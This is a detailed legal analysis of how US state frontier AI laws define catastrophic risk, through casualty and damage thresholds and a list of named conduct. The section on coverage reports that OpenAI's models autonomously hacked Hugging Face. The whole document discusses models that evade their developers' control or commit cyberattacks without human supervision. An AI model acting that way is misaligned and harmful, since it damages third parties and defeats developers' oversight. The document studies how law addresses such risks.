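# Casualty and damage thresholds in US state frontier AI laws: what the definitions of catastrophic harm cover and leave out

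## The three state laws and the definition they share

California, New York and Illinois each have a law for the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. All three are mainly disclosure laws, which require developers to publish how they handle the most serious dangers from their models and to report certain incidents to a state office. The legislatures call these dangers "catastrophic risk" and define the term in nearly identical words. A risk counts only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

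The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first of the three to become law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, but that text never took effect. On 27 March 2026 the state adopted the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaces the whole 2025 article with one close to California's law. The 2025 text used a different term, "critical harm", and defined it differently, so a statement about one version may not hold for the other. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

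Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require independent safety audits. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its two most demanding duties start a year later.

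*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) notes that Illinois and other states were pressing ahead with regulation six months after President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI. Congress could still preempt the state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. For now, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, since a developer is unlikely to withhold its advanced models from California, New York and Illinois.

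### Who is covered

The laws define a "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. In California and New York, the developer need only intend to use that much computing power. Illinois's definition doesn't mention intention, but its phrase "initiates the training of" probably covers the same companies. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

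The computing threshold can exclude advanced models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training, which the statutes also count. One reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the duties to assess and publish apply only to that model, not to the company's models below the threshold.

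In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener calls that a mistake. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold, which Anthropic has proposed since June that lawmakers lower to 10^25. A lower threshold would cover more models but leave the definition of harm unchanged. A hack by a covered model would still have to meet the casualty or damage figures to fit that definition.

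By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois give their supervising offices a broader role, which is to recommend any changes they think the law needs.

### The definition, element by element

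A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", but none of the three laws defines either word or attaches a probability to it. In ordinary usage, the phrase means that a competent developer could anticipate the danger and that the danger is more than trivial. This leaves much to the developer's judgement.

The risk must also arise from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The definition therefore covers unreleased models, which could be stolen from a company's servers or cause damage while only its staff use them. The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause.

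The definition also requires either that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that the property damaged or lost be worth more than one billion dollars. Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total. Property may be tangible or intangible, but each law excludes the lost value of equity, so a crash in a company's share price doesn't count toward the billion dollars.

Size alone does not settle the matter, because the harm must arise from "a single incident", and in that incident a frontier model must do at least one of three things:

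- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion seems mostly to repeat a condition already in the definition.

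If a developer can foresee that its new model could guide a small group through making a nerve agent, and that a release in a crowded station could seriously injure several hundred people, the risk meets every element of the definition, provided the guidance goes beyond what the group could have found in print. If the worst foreseeable release would instead injure 50 people, kill nobody and do little damage to property, the risk would not be catastrophic in the statutory sense, even though the model's help would be the same.

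The three definitions of catastrophic risk differ only in how they write numbers, their punctuation and an added "or". Davis Wright Tremaine correctly calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two, but the firm's paraphrase lists "fraud" among the crimes, a word that appears in none of the statutes. The statutory phrase is theft "by false pretense", which covers lying to obtain someone's property but may not cover every other kind of fraud.

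A more consequential difference is within California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk once for the duties to publish and report and again, in the Labor Code, for whistleblower protection. The second definition replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", so a safety employee at a frontier developer in California is also protected when warning about models below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois uses the narrower term, "frontier model", for whistleblowers too. If most of a leading company's models fall below that threshold, as Anthropic's did in 2026, the choice of term determines how much of the company's work an employee can safely raise the alarm about under these laws.

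### What the definition switches on

A large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The laws list ten subjects for the framework, including the capability levels at which the developer would regard a model as able to pose such a risk, the safeguards it applies at those levels, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models against theft. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

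When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller companies need only report basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must separately send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All three legislatures exempted these separate summaries from public-records requests, so the public does not see them.

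No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

California and Illinois also protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, the events that developers must report to the state. The protection applies when such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Both states require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee. Davis Wright Tremaine counts this among the features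 that Illinois added to California's approach, but California already required it. California's remedies go further than those in the Illinois section because they include attorney's fees and court orders. In California, once an employee has shown that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must also justify its actions by clear and convincing evidence.

Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to examine whether it has complied with the framework and disclosure duties, including whether it follows its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not require the auditor to certify that a model is safe. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

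The remaining differences between the laws lie mostly in dates, offices and sums:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
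| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

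New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file an ownership statement and share the cost of running the scheme. The penalty is $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or false. These requirements depend on a company's size, not on catastrophic risk.

The penalties in the last row of the table apply only to large frontier developers, and only the state attorney general can seek them. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under these provisions.

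### No ban on the harm and no new liability for it

The definition mainly describes what a developer must consider in advance. It also applies afterwards, because a developer must report the harm if a catastrophic risk materialises. But none of the three laws forbids a developer to cause such harm or requires it to compensate the victims. A developer can be penalised for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement, or departing from its own framework. Illinois also penalises failing to have the audit done. If a model helped to kill a thousand people, its developer would owe nothing under these laws as long as it had published an honest framework, followed it, and reported the incident on time.

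A developer might still owe a great deal under other laws. Under all three state laws, the new duties add to existing legal obligations rather than replace them, so ordinary negligence claims and criminal law are unaffected. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards led to it, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported in November. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits based on violations of the new laws. The New York State Senate text also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

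*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma about evidence, in which regulating too early may entrench the wrong policies and waiting may leave the public exposed. On this account, the law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and allows the state to check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the definition, because companies only have to produce evidence about the risks that fall within it.

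The reach of the two figures therefore matters even if no catastrophe ever happens. People often describe them as a catch-all for any sufficiently large AI disaster. If that is right, a large frontier developer must look for every foreseeable way its model could contribute to 51 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, including ways no legislator had in mind. If the figures only narrow a fixed list of dangers, a developer could leave an entire class of deadly accidents out of its framework and still fully comply.

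## Catch-all or filter: how the threshold relates to the list of categories

The casualty and damage figures in the three state laws filter a fixed list of dangers. A disaster that involves none of the three named kinds of conduct therefore falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however many people it kills.

A statute can join a list to a threshold in two ways. In a catch-all, a harm counts if it is on the list or is large enough. In a filter, a harm counts only if it is on the list and is large enough. Let N mean that the harm involves named conduct, and T that it exceeds the threshold:

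- Catch-all: a harm counts if N ∨ T (N or T).
- Filter: a harm counts if N ∧ T (N and T).

Both structures count large harms that are on the list and exclude small harms that aren't. They differ on small harms that are on the list and large harms that aren't. If a model escapes its developer's control and does $40,000 of damage, a catch-all counts the harm because evading control is on the list, while a filter excludes it because the damage is too small. If engineers follow a model's mistaken advice about a dam, and the dam fails and kills 300 people, a catch-all counts the deaths for their number alone. A filter excludes them because the model didn't help anyone make a weapon, do anything that would be a crime if a person did it, or evade anyone's control.

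The current definition has more parts than this, but an "and" joins its list to its threshold. Let P mean that the harm exceeds the casualty figure, D that it exceeds the property-damage figure, and I that it arises from a single incident. Leaving aside the exclusions, a harm must then satisfy

(P ∨ D) ∧ I ∧ N

The "or" inside the brackets probably causes much of the confusion. It applies only to the two measures of size, so meeting either one does not remove the formula's conduct requirement.

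### Whether the list applies to deaths

The formula depends on how one reads a single long sentence. In the New York State Senate text, as in the other two laws, the deaths and injuries come first and the property damage second. Then comes the phrase "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". That phrase could qualify both kinds of harm or only the nearer one. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) set out the casualties as item (a) and the property damage as item (b), with the list running on from (b). A reader of that layout could conclude that the list restricts only property damage:

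P ∨ (D ∧ I ∧ N)

The laws would then have a catch-all for deaths, because any foreseeable and material risk of 51 casualties would count as catastrophic, whatever the model did.

This reading has some legal support. Under the rule of the last antecedent, courts presume that a qualifying phrase applies only to the words just before it. The California Supreme Court followed the rule in *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), where a list of disciplinary measures ended with "transfer for purposes of punishment". It held that "for purposes of punishment" described only transfers. The court also treated a comma before such a phrase as evidence that the phrase applies to the whole list. The current definition has no comma there, but the 2025 RAISE text had one, and so did an early draft of SB 53, judging by the wording in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

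The reading that the list restricts only property damage still fails, mainly because the list includes murder and assault, which are crimes against people and seldom damage property. Including them would then have almost no effect, a result that courts try to avoid. The drafting history also counts against this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, sets out casualties and property damage separately and then adds, "Such harm must arise from a single incident". The analysis doesn't bind a court, but California judges often consult documents of this kind when a statute is ambiguous.

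### How summaries blur the structure

Many published descriptions give only the numerical thresholds. Johnson's explainer for the news site CalMatters, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, describes catastrophic risk as a model's demonstrated ability to kill or injure 50 or more people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons elsewhere, but as examples of what companies must test for. Under this description, the test is T alone, so the dam failure counts.

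*SB 53*, an article from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, presents the casualty and damage thresholds and the categories as alternatives. It lists four things a model might do, joined by "or": cause the casualties or the damage, help with a weapon, autonomously commit major crimes or cyberattacks, or evade control. This reading, N ∨ T, is a true catch-all and would cover both the dam failure and the runaway model that did $40,000 of damage. Neither is a catastrophic risk under the law itself.

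Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the opposite error by leaving out the casualty and damage thresholds. It defines catastrophic risks only as weapons attacks, autonomous criminal activity and loss of control. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* links these thresholds to the list of categories, as the statute does.

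People close to the bill used the same shorthand. The synopsis of the September committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which also omits serious injuries. Anthropic's letter of support, which the analysis reprints, refers to risks that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". The figures are easier to remember than the list, but a company that planned by the shorthand would prepare for different dangers from those in the statute.

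### How the wording changed

Legislators had an alternative to a pure filter in California's vetoed SB 1047, whose definition of "critical harm" included a catch-all clause for dangers that its drafters had not listed. The table follows the definition from that bill to the current laws. In the table, "weapon" means a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and "culpable crimes" means crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

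| Text | People | Money | List | Limit to one incident | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million of damage | Weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; culpable crimes with limited human oversight | None | Yes |
| SB 53, March 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion, "rights in money or property" | Weapon; any cyberattack; culpable crimes with limited human intervention; evading control | None | No |
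| 2025 RAISE text, passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion, "rights in money or property" | Weapon; culpable crimes with no meaningful human intervention | None | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion, "rights in money or property" | Four "dangerous capabilities", defined separately | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | No |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025, later enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, "property" | Three kinds of named conduct | Single incident | No |
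| Amended RAISE Act, March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, "property" | Same as SB 53 | Single incident | No |

### What SB 1047's catch-all clause could have reached

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set a threshold of harm for each category on its list. A weapon counted if its creation or use resulted in mass casualties. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them. The same two thresholds applied when a model acted with limited human oversight and its conduct would have been a culpable crime if committed by a person. The fourth category covered other "grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

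Read at full breadth, that clause would have made the rest of the list redundant. The first three items have the form N ∧ T. If the fourth covers every unlisted harm of the same size, it has the form ¬N ∧ T, where ¬N means "not N". The whole definition is then

(N ∧ T) ∨ (¬N ∧ T)

which simplifies to T. Size alone would decide, and the listed dangers would serve only as examples.

Under the rule of *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), courts read general words that follow a list of specific ones as covering only things of the same kind. The Federal Arbitration Act, for example, exempts the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers" engaged in foreign or interstate commerce. In *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the general phrase covered only transportation workers, because seamen and railroad employees both work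 in transportation. California's Civil Code states a similar maxim: "Particular expressions qualify those which are general."

The rule is a presumption, and courts set it aside when the text indicates a different meaning. In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), the Supreme Court read "any other law enforcement officer", following a mention of customs and excise officers, to include prison officers. The majority saw no sign that Congress had meant only officers who did similar work.

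Lawyers would have argued over what "kind" the harms in SB 1047 had in common. The clause specifies that new harms must resemble the listed ones in severity, which favours a broad reading because courts would arguably have had no reason to require any other resemblance. The clause also mentions public safety and security, so a purely financial loss such as a stock-market crash would have been hard to fit in. A developer would probably have argued for a narrower reading. Each listed harm involves a weapon, an attack or conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, so on this reading the clause should cover only harms with a similar element of wrongdoing.

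The clause would have covered some cases on either reading. Suppose a person builds a large conventional bomb with a model's detailed help and kills 200 people. SB 1047's first three items would not have covered this case, because the bomb is not one of the four listed kinds of weapon, the attack involves no computer network, and a human rather than the model commits the crime. The clause very likely would have covered it. The developer's main defence would have been the bill's exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. None of the three current laws covers the bombing, because it involves none of the conduct they name.

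Dropping the catch-all clause did not always narrow the law. Suppose a radiological device injures nobody but contaminates a business district, ruining several billion dollars' worth of buildings. SB 1047's weapons category required mass casualties, so this harm could have counted only under the catch-all clause. The current laws cover it directly if a model gave expert-level help, because property damage can now meet the threshold for every kind of conduct they list.

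The dam failure is harder to classify. The broad reading includes it because three hundred deaths are as severe as the listed harms and a collapsing dam plainly endangers public safety. The narrow reading excludes it because mistaken advice is not an attack and, without gross carelessness, is nothing like a crime. The broad reading seems better because the clause includes its own test for whether a harm is similar enough to count. But no court ever had to choose between the readings, and a developer in 2025 could not have been sure which applied.

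### What each draft of SB 53 added and dropped

By 27 March 2025 the catch-all clause was gone. SB 53 was then mainly a whistleblower bill, and its term was "critical risk". The draft that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed replaced "mass casualties" with more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and doubled the dollar figure to $1 billion. It also expanded the list of categories so that any cyberattack could count, whether or not it targeted critical infrastructure, and made a model's evasion of control a separate item. The list therefore included some of the harms that the clause might have covered, but not accidents like the dam failure.

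The July draft added the first limit on how harms could accumulate by requiring them to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". It also put the list into a separate definition of "dangerous capability", a model's capacity to do any of four things. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in an earlier analysis also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists these as giving expert-level help with a weapon, conducting or assisting in a cyberattack, committing certain crimes with limited human intervention, and evading control. The crimes were now extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony", a narrower group than all crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

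SB 1047 had moved in the opposite direction. In June 2024 its crime item covered only serious or violent felonies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), but the August version widened it to all culpable crimes. Under the June wording, damage from cyberattacks could also add up "over multiple related incidents", which the final bill called a "series of cyberattacks".

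SB 53 took its final form in early September 2025. The casualty figure had already fallen to 50 in the version of 2 September, according to a floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The amendments of 5 September folded the dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. By then the wording differed from July's in several ways that mattered more than the layout:

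- "Scheme, or course of conduct" had gone, leaving only a single incident.
- A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, so help given to a human hacker no longer qualified.
- Murder and assault had replaced the broader class of serious or violent felonies, which in California includes arson and kidnapping.
- "Property" had replaced "rights in money or property", a phrase that could have covered more kinds of financial loss.

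The September amendments also added exclusions for publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity and lost equity value. Halving the casualty threshold widened the definition, but nearly every other change narrowed it. Suppose a criminal gang used a model's help to hack a hospital network and 70 patients died. This would not have met July's definition because the threshold was 100. It would meet September's threshold of 50, but the definition would still exclude it because humans directed the attack.

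These changes came so late that the committee's analysis mixes the drafts. Its summary of the bill refers to damage to "property", while its commentary still uses "rights in money or property". The committee noted that the amendments had gone into print late the previous week and that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

### Why the clause disappeared

Neither the Senate Judiciary Committee nor the Assembly's privacy committee gave a reason for leaving the catch-all clause out of SB 53. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 does not explain the omission either. In the passages of his message that the committee reprints, he objects that the bill singled out the largest models and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings, but he does not criticize its definition of harm.

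The committee did explain why SB 53 has a list. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond that already posed by earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee said the definition followed this advice because each item on the list is something that once required expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might point a user to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making one. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that the high threshold would limit the law to "only the most dire situations".

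The committee's reasoning favours a closed list, because a clause that admits any comparably severe harm selects by size and ignores how much frontier models add to the risk. It doesn't fully justify California's list, though, because it supports including the listed dangers better than it supports excluding others. For example, a frontier model can also give new kinds of advice to dam engineers, and the marginal risk of that advice could be large.

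Opposition from industry probably mattered too. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called the definition "vague and overreaching" even without the clause, and objected to "highly abstract risks" such as a model's evasion of human control. An association that found a closed list too vague would surely have fought a clause for unnamed harms. According to the September committee analysis, the later amendments, including the narrowing of various definitions, were meant "to address opposition concerns". Johnson reports that Encode, one of the bill's co-sponsors, said the governor's office had helped shape the final text. This evidence explains the cuts of September 2025. The clause had been removed at least five months earlier, so applying the evidence to it is an inference.

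The open-ended clause would have burdened developers more in SB 1047, which included it, than in SB 53, which did not. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so uncertainty about the clause would have left companies unsure which products they could lawfully sell. In SB 53, the same uncertainty would have affected what they had to assess and publish.

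### New York's two definitions

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, while SB 53 was still changing. That version, archived in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was also a filter. Its definition of critical harm required at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

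The second route required both of its conditions to hold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who went through the bill clause by clause and supported it, summarized the definition as requiring an act that was autonomous, or a weapons risk, or a crime. His summary replaces the "and" between the two conditions with an "or". Under his reading, a human criminal's use of a model to defraud banks of $1 billion would qualify, but it would not qualify under the bill's text because a human would be directing the fraud.

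The route was still wide. It covered reckless crimes as well as intentional ones, including New York's second-degree manslaughter, which is recklessly causing a death. How much further it went is uncertain, because New York's penal law uses the term "criminal negligence" where the RAISE text had "gross negligence". The text also didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so harms from many separate events could in principle add up to 100 people or $1 billion.

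A further clause pulled the other way. When another person inflicted the harm, the 2025 text attributed it to the developer only on three conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

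The conditions resemble those that courts use in negligence cases to decide whether a third party's act relieves the defendant of responsibility. They mattered most for weapons, because a person, not the model, would usually release the nerve agent. The second condition was the hardest to meet. A developer might foresee that one user in many millions would attempt an attack, and still argue that the attack was not a *probable* consequence of releasing the model. If a court had accepted that argument, the clause could have excluded many of the weapons cases that the first route seemed to cover.

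This definition was replaced more because of bargaining than because lawmakers reassessed the risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless the legislature replaced its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that kept several New York provisions but adopted California's definition of harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that aligning the two laws more closely may make it easier for developers to comply in several states.

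The amended RAISE Act lowered the casualty threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50 and kept the $1 billion damage threshold, but it also narrowed much of the list of categories. MultiState describes only the change in numbers, which implies that the amended law covers everything the 2025 text did and more. The amendments replaced the broad class of culpable crimes with murder, assault, extortion, theft and cyberattacks. Some reckless conduct may still be covered, because New York's crime of assault includes recklessly injuring someone. The weapons category now requires expert-level assistance from the model, and the harm must now come from a single incident. Two other changes widened the law. A model's evasion of control now counts even if its conduct would not be a crime. The amendments also removed the special conditions for harm by another person, leaving the general test of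 whether the developer's activities materially contributed.

One version can therefore cover an event that the other leaves out. If a model's expert guidance enables a nerve-agent attack that seriously injures 60 people, the amended RAISE Act covers it, but the 2025 text does not because too few people are hurt to meet its threshold. If a model that controls a chain of warehouses without human supervision destroys $2 billion of goods, in a way that would be criminal mischief if a person had done it, the 2025 text covers the loss. The amended RAISE Act covers it only if the destruction is also a cyberattack or the model has evaded control.

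## Fifty people or one billion dollars: what is counted

A harm that involves named conduct must also be large enough, and the three laws measure its size in two ways that never combine. Let *d* be the number of people killed, *s* the number who suffer serious injury but survive, and *m* the value of the property damaged or lost. A harm exceeds the threshold if

d + s > 50, or m > $1,000,000,000

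Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries meet the threshold of more than 50 casualties. Exactly 50 casualties or exactly $1 billion in damage would not meet it, because the California Legislature wrote "more than" before both figures and the other two states copied the wording. Someone who is seriously injured and dies of the injury a month later counts once. The laws do not limit the count to state residents or Americans, and they do not exclude attackers. If three people die while releasing a nerve agent they made with a model's help, their deaths count along with those of their victims.

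An incident with 49 casualties and $999 million of property damage meets neither test. A legislature that wanted to include it could have added the two fractions:

(d + s)/50 + m/$1 billion > 1

This incident would then score about 1.98, nearly twice the threshold. Federal workplace safety rules use a similar sum for air that contains several toxic chemicals, so that an employer can't expose workers to a harmful mixture by keeping each chemical just under its own limit.

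The two thresholds are roughly comparable if all the casualties are deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023 prices. At that rate, 51 deaths come to about $673 million, and $1 billion is equivalent to about 76 deaths. But the department values a "serious" injury, the third of six levels on a standard medical scale, at 10.5 percent of a death, so 51 of them come to about $71 million. An incident that seriously injures 51 people therefore exceeds the threshold, but one that destroys $900 million of property does not, even though the loss is more than twelve times as large by this measure.

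### Which injuries are serious

None of the three laws defines "serious injury". Other state laws define similar terms for their own purposes, and the definitions differ widely:

| Law | Term | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| California Penal Code, section 243 | Serious bodily injury | A serious impairment of physical condition, such as a concussion, a broken bone or a wound that needs extensive stitching |
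| California Labor Code, section 6302 (accidents at work) | Serious injury or illness | A hospital stay for more than observation or tests, an amputation, loss of an eye, or serious permanent disfigurement |
| New York Penal Law, section 10.00 | Serious physical injury | A substantial risk of death, serious and protracted disfigurement, or protracted impairment of health or of an organ |
| New York Insurance Law, section 5102 (car crashes) | Serious injury | A fracture, significant disfigurement, lasting loss of function, or 90 days unable to carry on most normal activities |

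Illinois's criminal code uses "great bodily harm" and leaves its meaning to judges and juries. A broken wrist that heals in six weeks is serious under California's Penal Code and New York's Insurance Law, but probably not under New York's Penal Law. None of these definitions binds a court interpreting the AI laws. The New York insurance rule is closest to those laws in wording, and the California workplace rule is perhaps closest in purpose, since it also helps determine when a company must report an accident to the state.

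The choice of meaning could decide whether a real attack meets the threshold. In March 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on several Tokyo subway trains. At least 12 people died and more than 5,000 sought medical help. Hospitals classed 17 patients as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill, mostly with vision problems. The critical and severe cases alone total 54, just over the threshold of 50. If a court required lasting impairment, many of the 37 severe cases might not count, and the total could fall below 50. If it counted every moderate case, the total would pass 1,000. A developer can't know in advance how quickly victims would recover, so the safer course is to plan for the wider meaning.

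It is less clear whether psychiatric injury counts. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury", without specifying that it must be bodily or physical. The California Legislature was more specific elsewhere in the law. Two kinds of critical safety incident require death or "bodily injury", and the 24-hour reporting rule refers to "serious physical injury". Courts usually presume that different words in one statute mean different things, and the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly kept all three phrases. In *Eastern Airlines v. Floyd* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused compensation for purely mental harm to passengers on a plane that nearly crashed, because the governing treaty covered only "bodily injury". Courts have been more generous where the text has no such adjective. In *Bissonette v. Compo* (2003), a New York appeals court accepted that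 an emotional injury from a car crash can by itself be a "serious injury" under the state's insurance law.

Developers would reply that "serious injury" means physical injury, because the phrase stands next to "death" and because weapons, murder and assault mainly endanger the body. Still, it seems slightly better to count a diagnosed mental disorder that leaves someone unable to work, especially in California, where SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally. Ordinary fear and distress would surely not count. The choice of reading matters most for an attack with few deaths and many witnesses.

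The case for counting delayed illness is stronger. The laws' list of named conduct includes biological weapons, which harm people by making them ill. If "injury" excluded disease, survivors of a smallpox attack would not be counted. The laws also set no time limit. Suppose a radiological device exposes 100,000 people and raises each person's lifetime risk of cancer by a tenth of a percentage point. About 100 of them would develop cancer as a result. A developer can estimate that number before releasing a model, so it can include the danger in its risk assessment. Counting the harm after an attack would be harder, because nobody could tell which cancers the device had caused, and most would not appear for years.

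### Stolen money and cryptocurrency

The statutory definition of property is broader than many commercial ones because it includes intangible property. The standard liability policy that American businesses buy, for example, covers damage only to tangible property and states that electronic data is not tangible. California's Civil Code counts money, debts and the right to recover money by a lawsuit as personal property. The list of named conduct also suggests that property includes money, since it names "extortion, or theft", and thieves and extortionists mostly take money.

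Cryptocurrency almost certainly counts as property too. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a dispute over a stolen internet domain name, a federal appeals court applying California law set out three conditions for a property right in something intangible. The interest must be precisely definable, someone must be able to possess or control it exclusively, and the owner must have a legitimate claim to that exclusivity. Bitcoin holdings meet all three, because the amount is exact and whoever has the private key controls it. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. A theft of that size would exceed the $1 billion threshold, but people directed the Bybit theft, and the law would cover a similar one only if it also involved conduct the law names.

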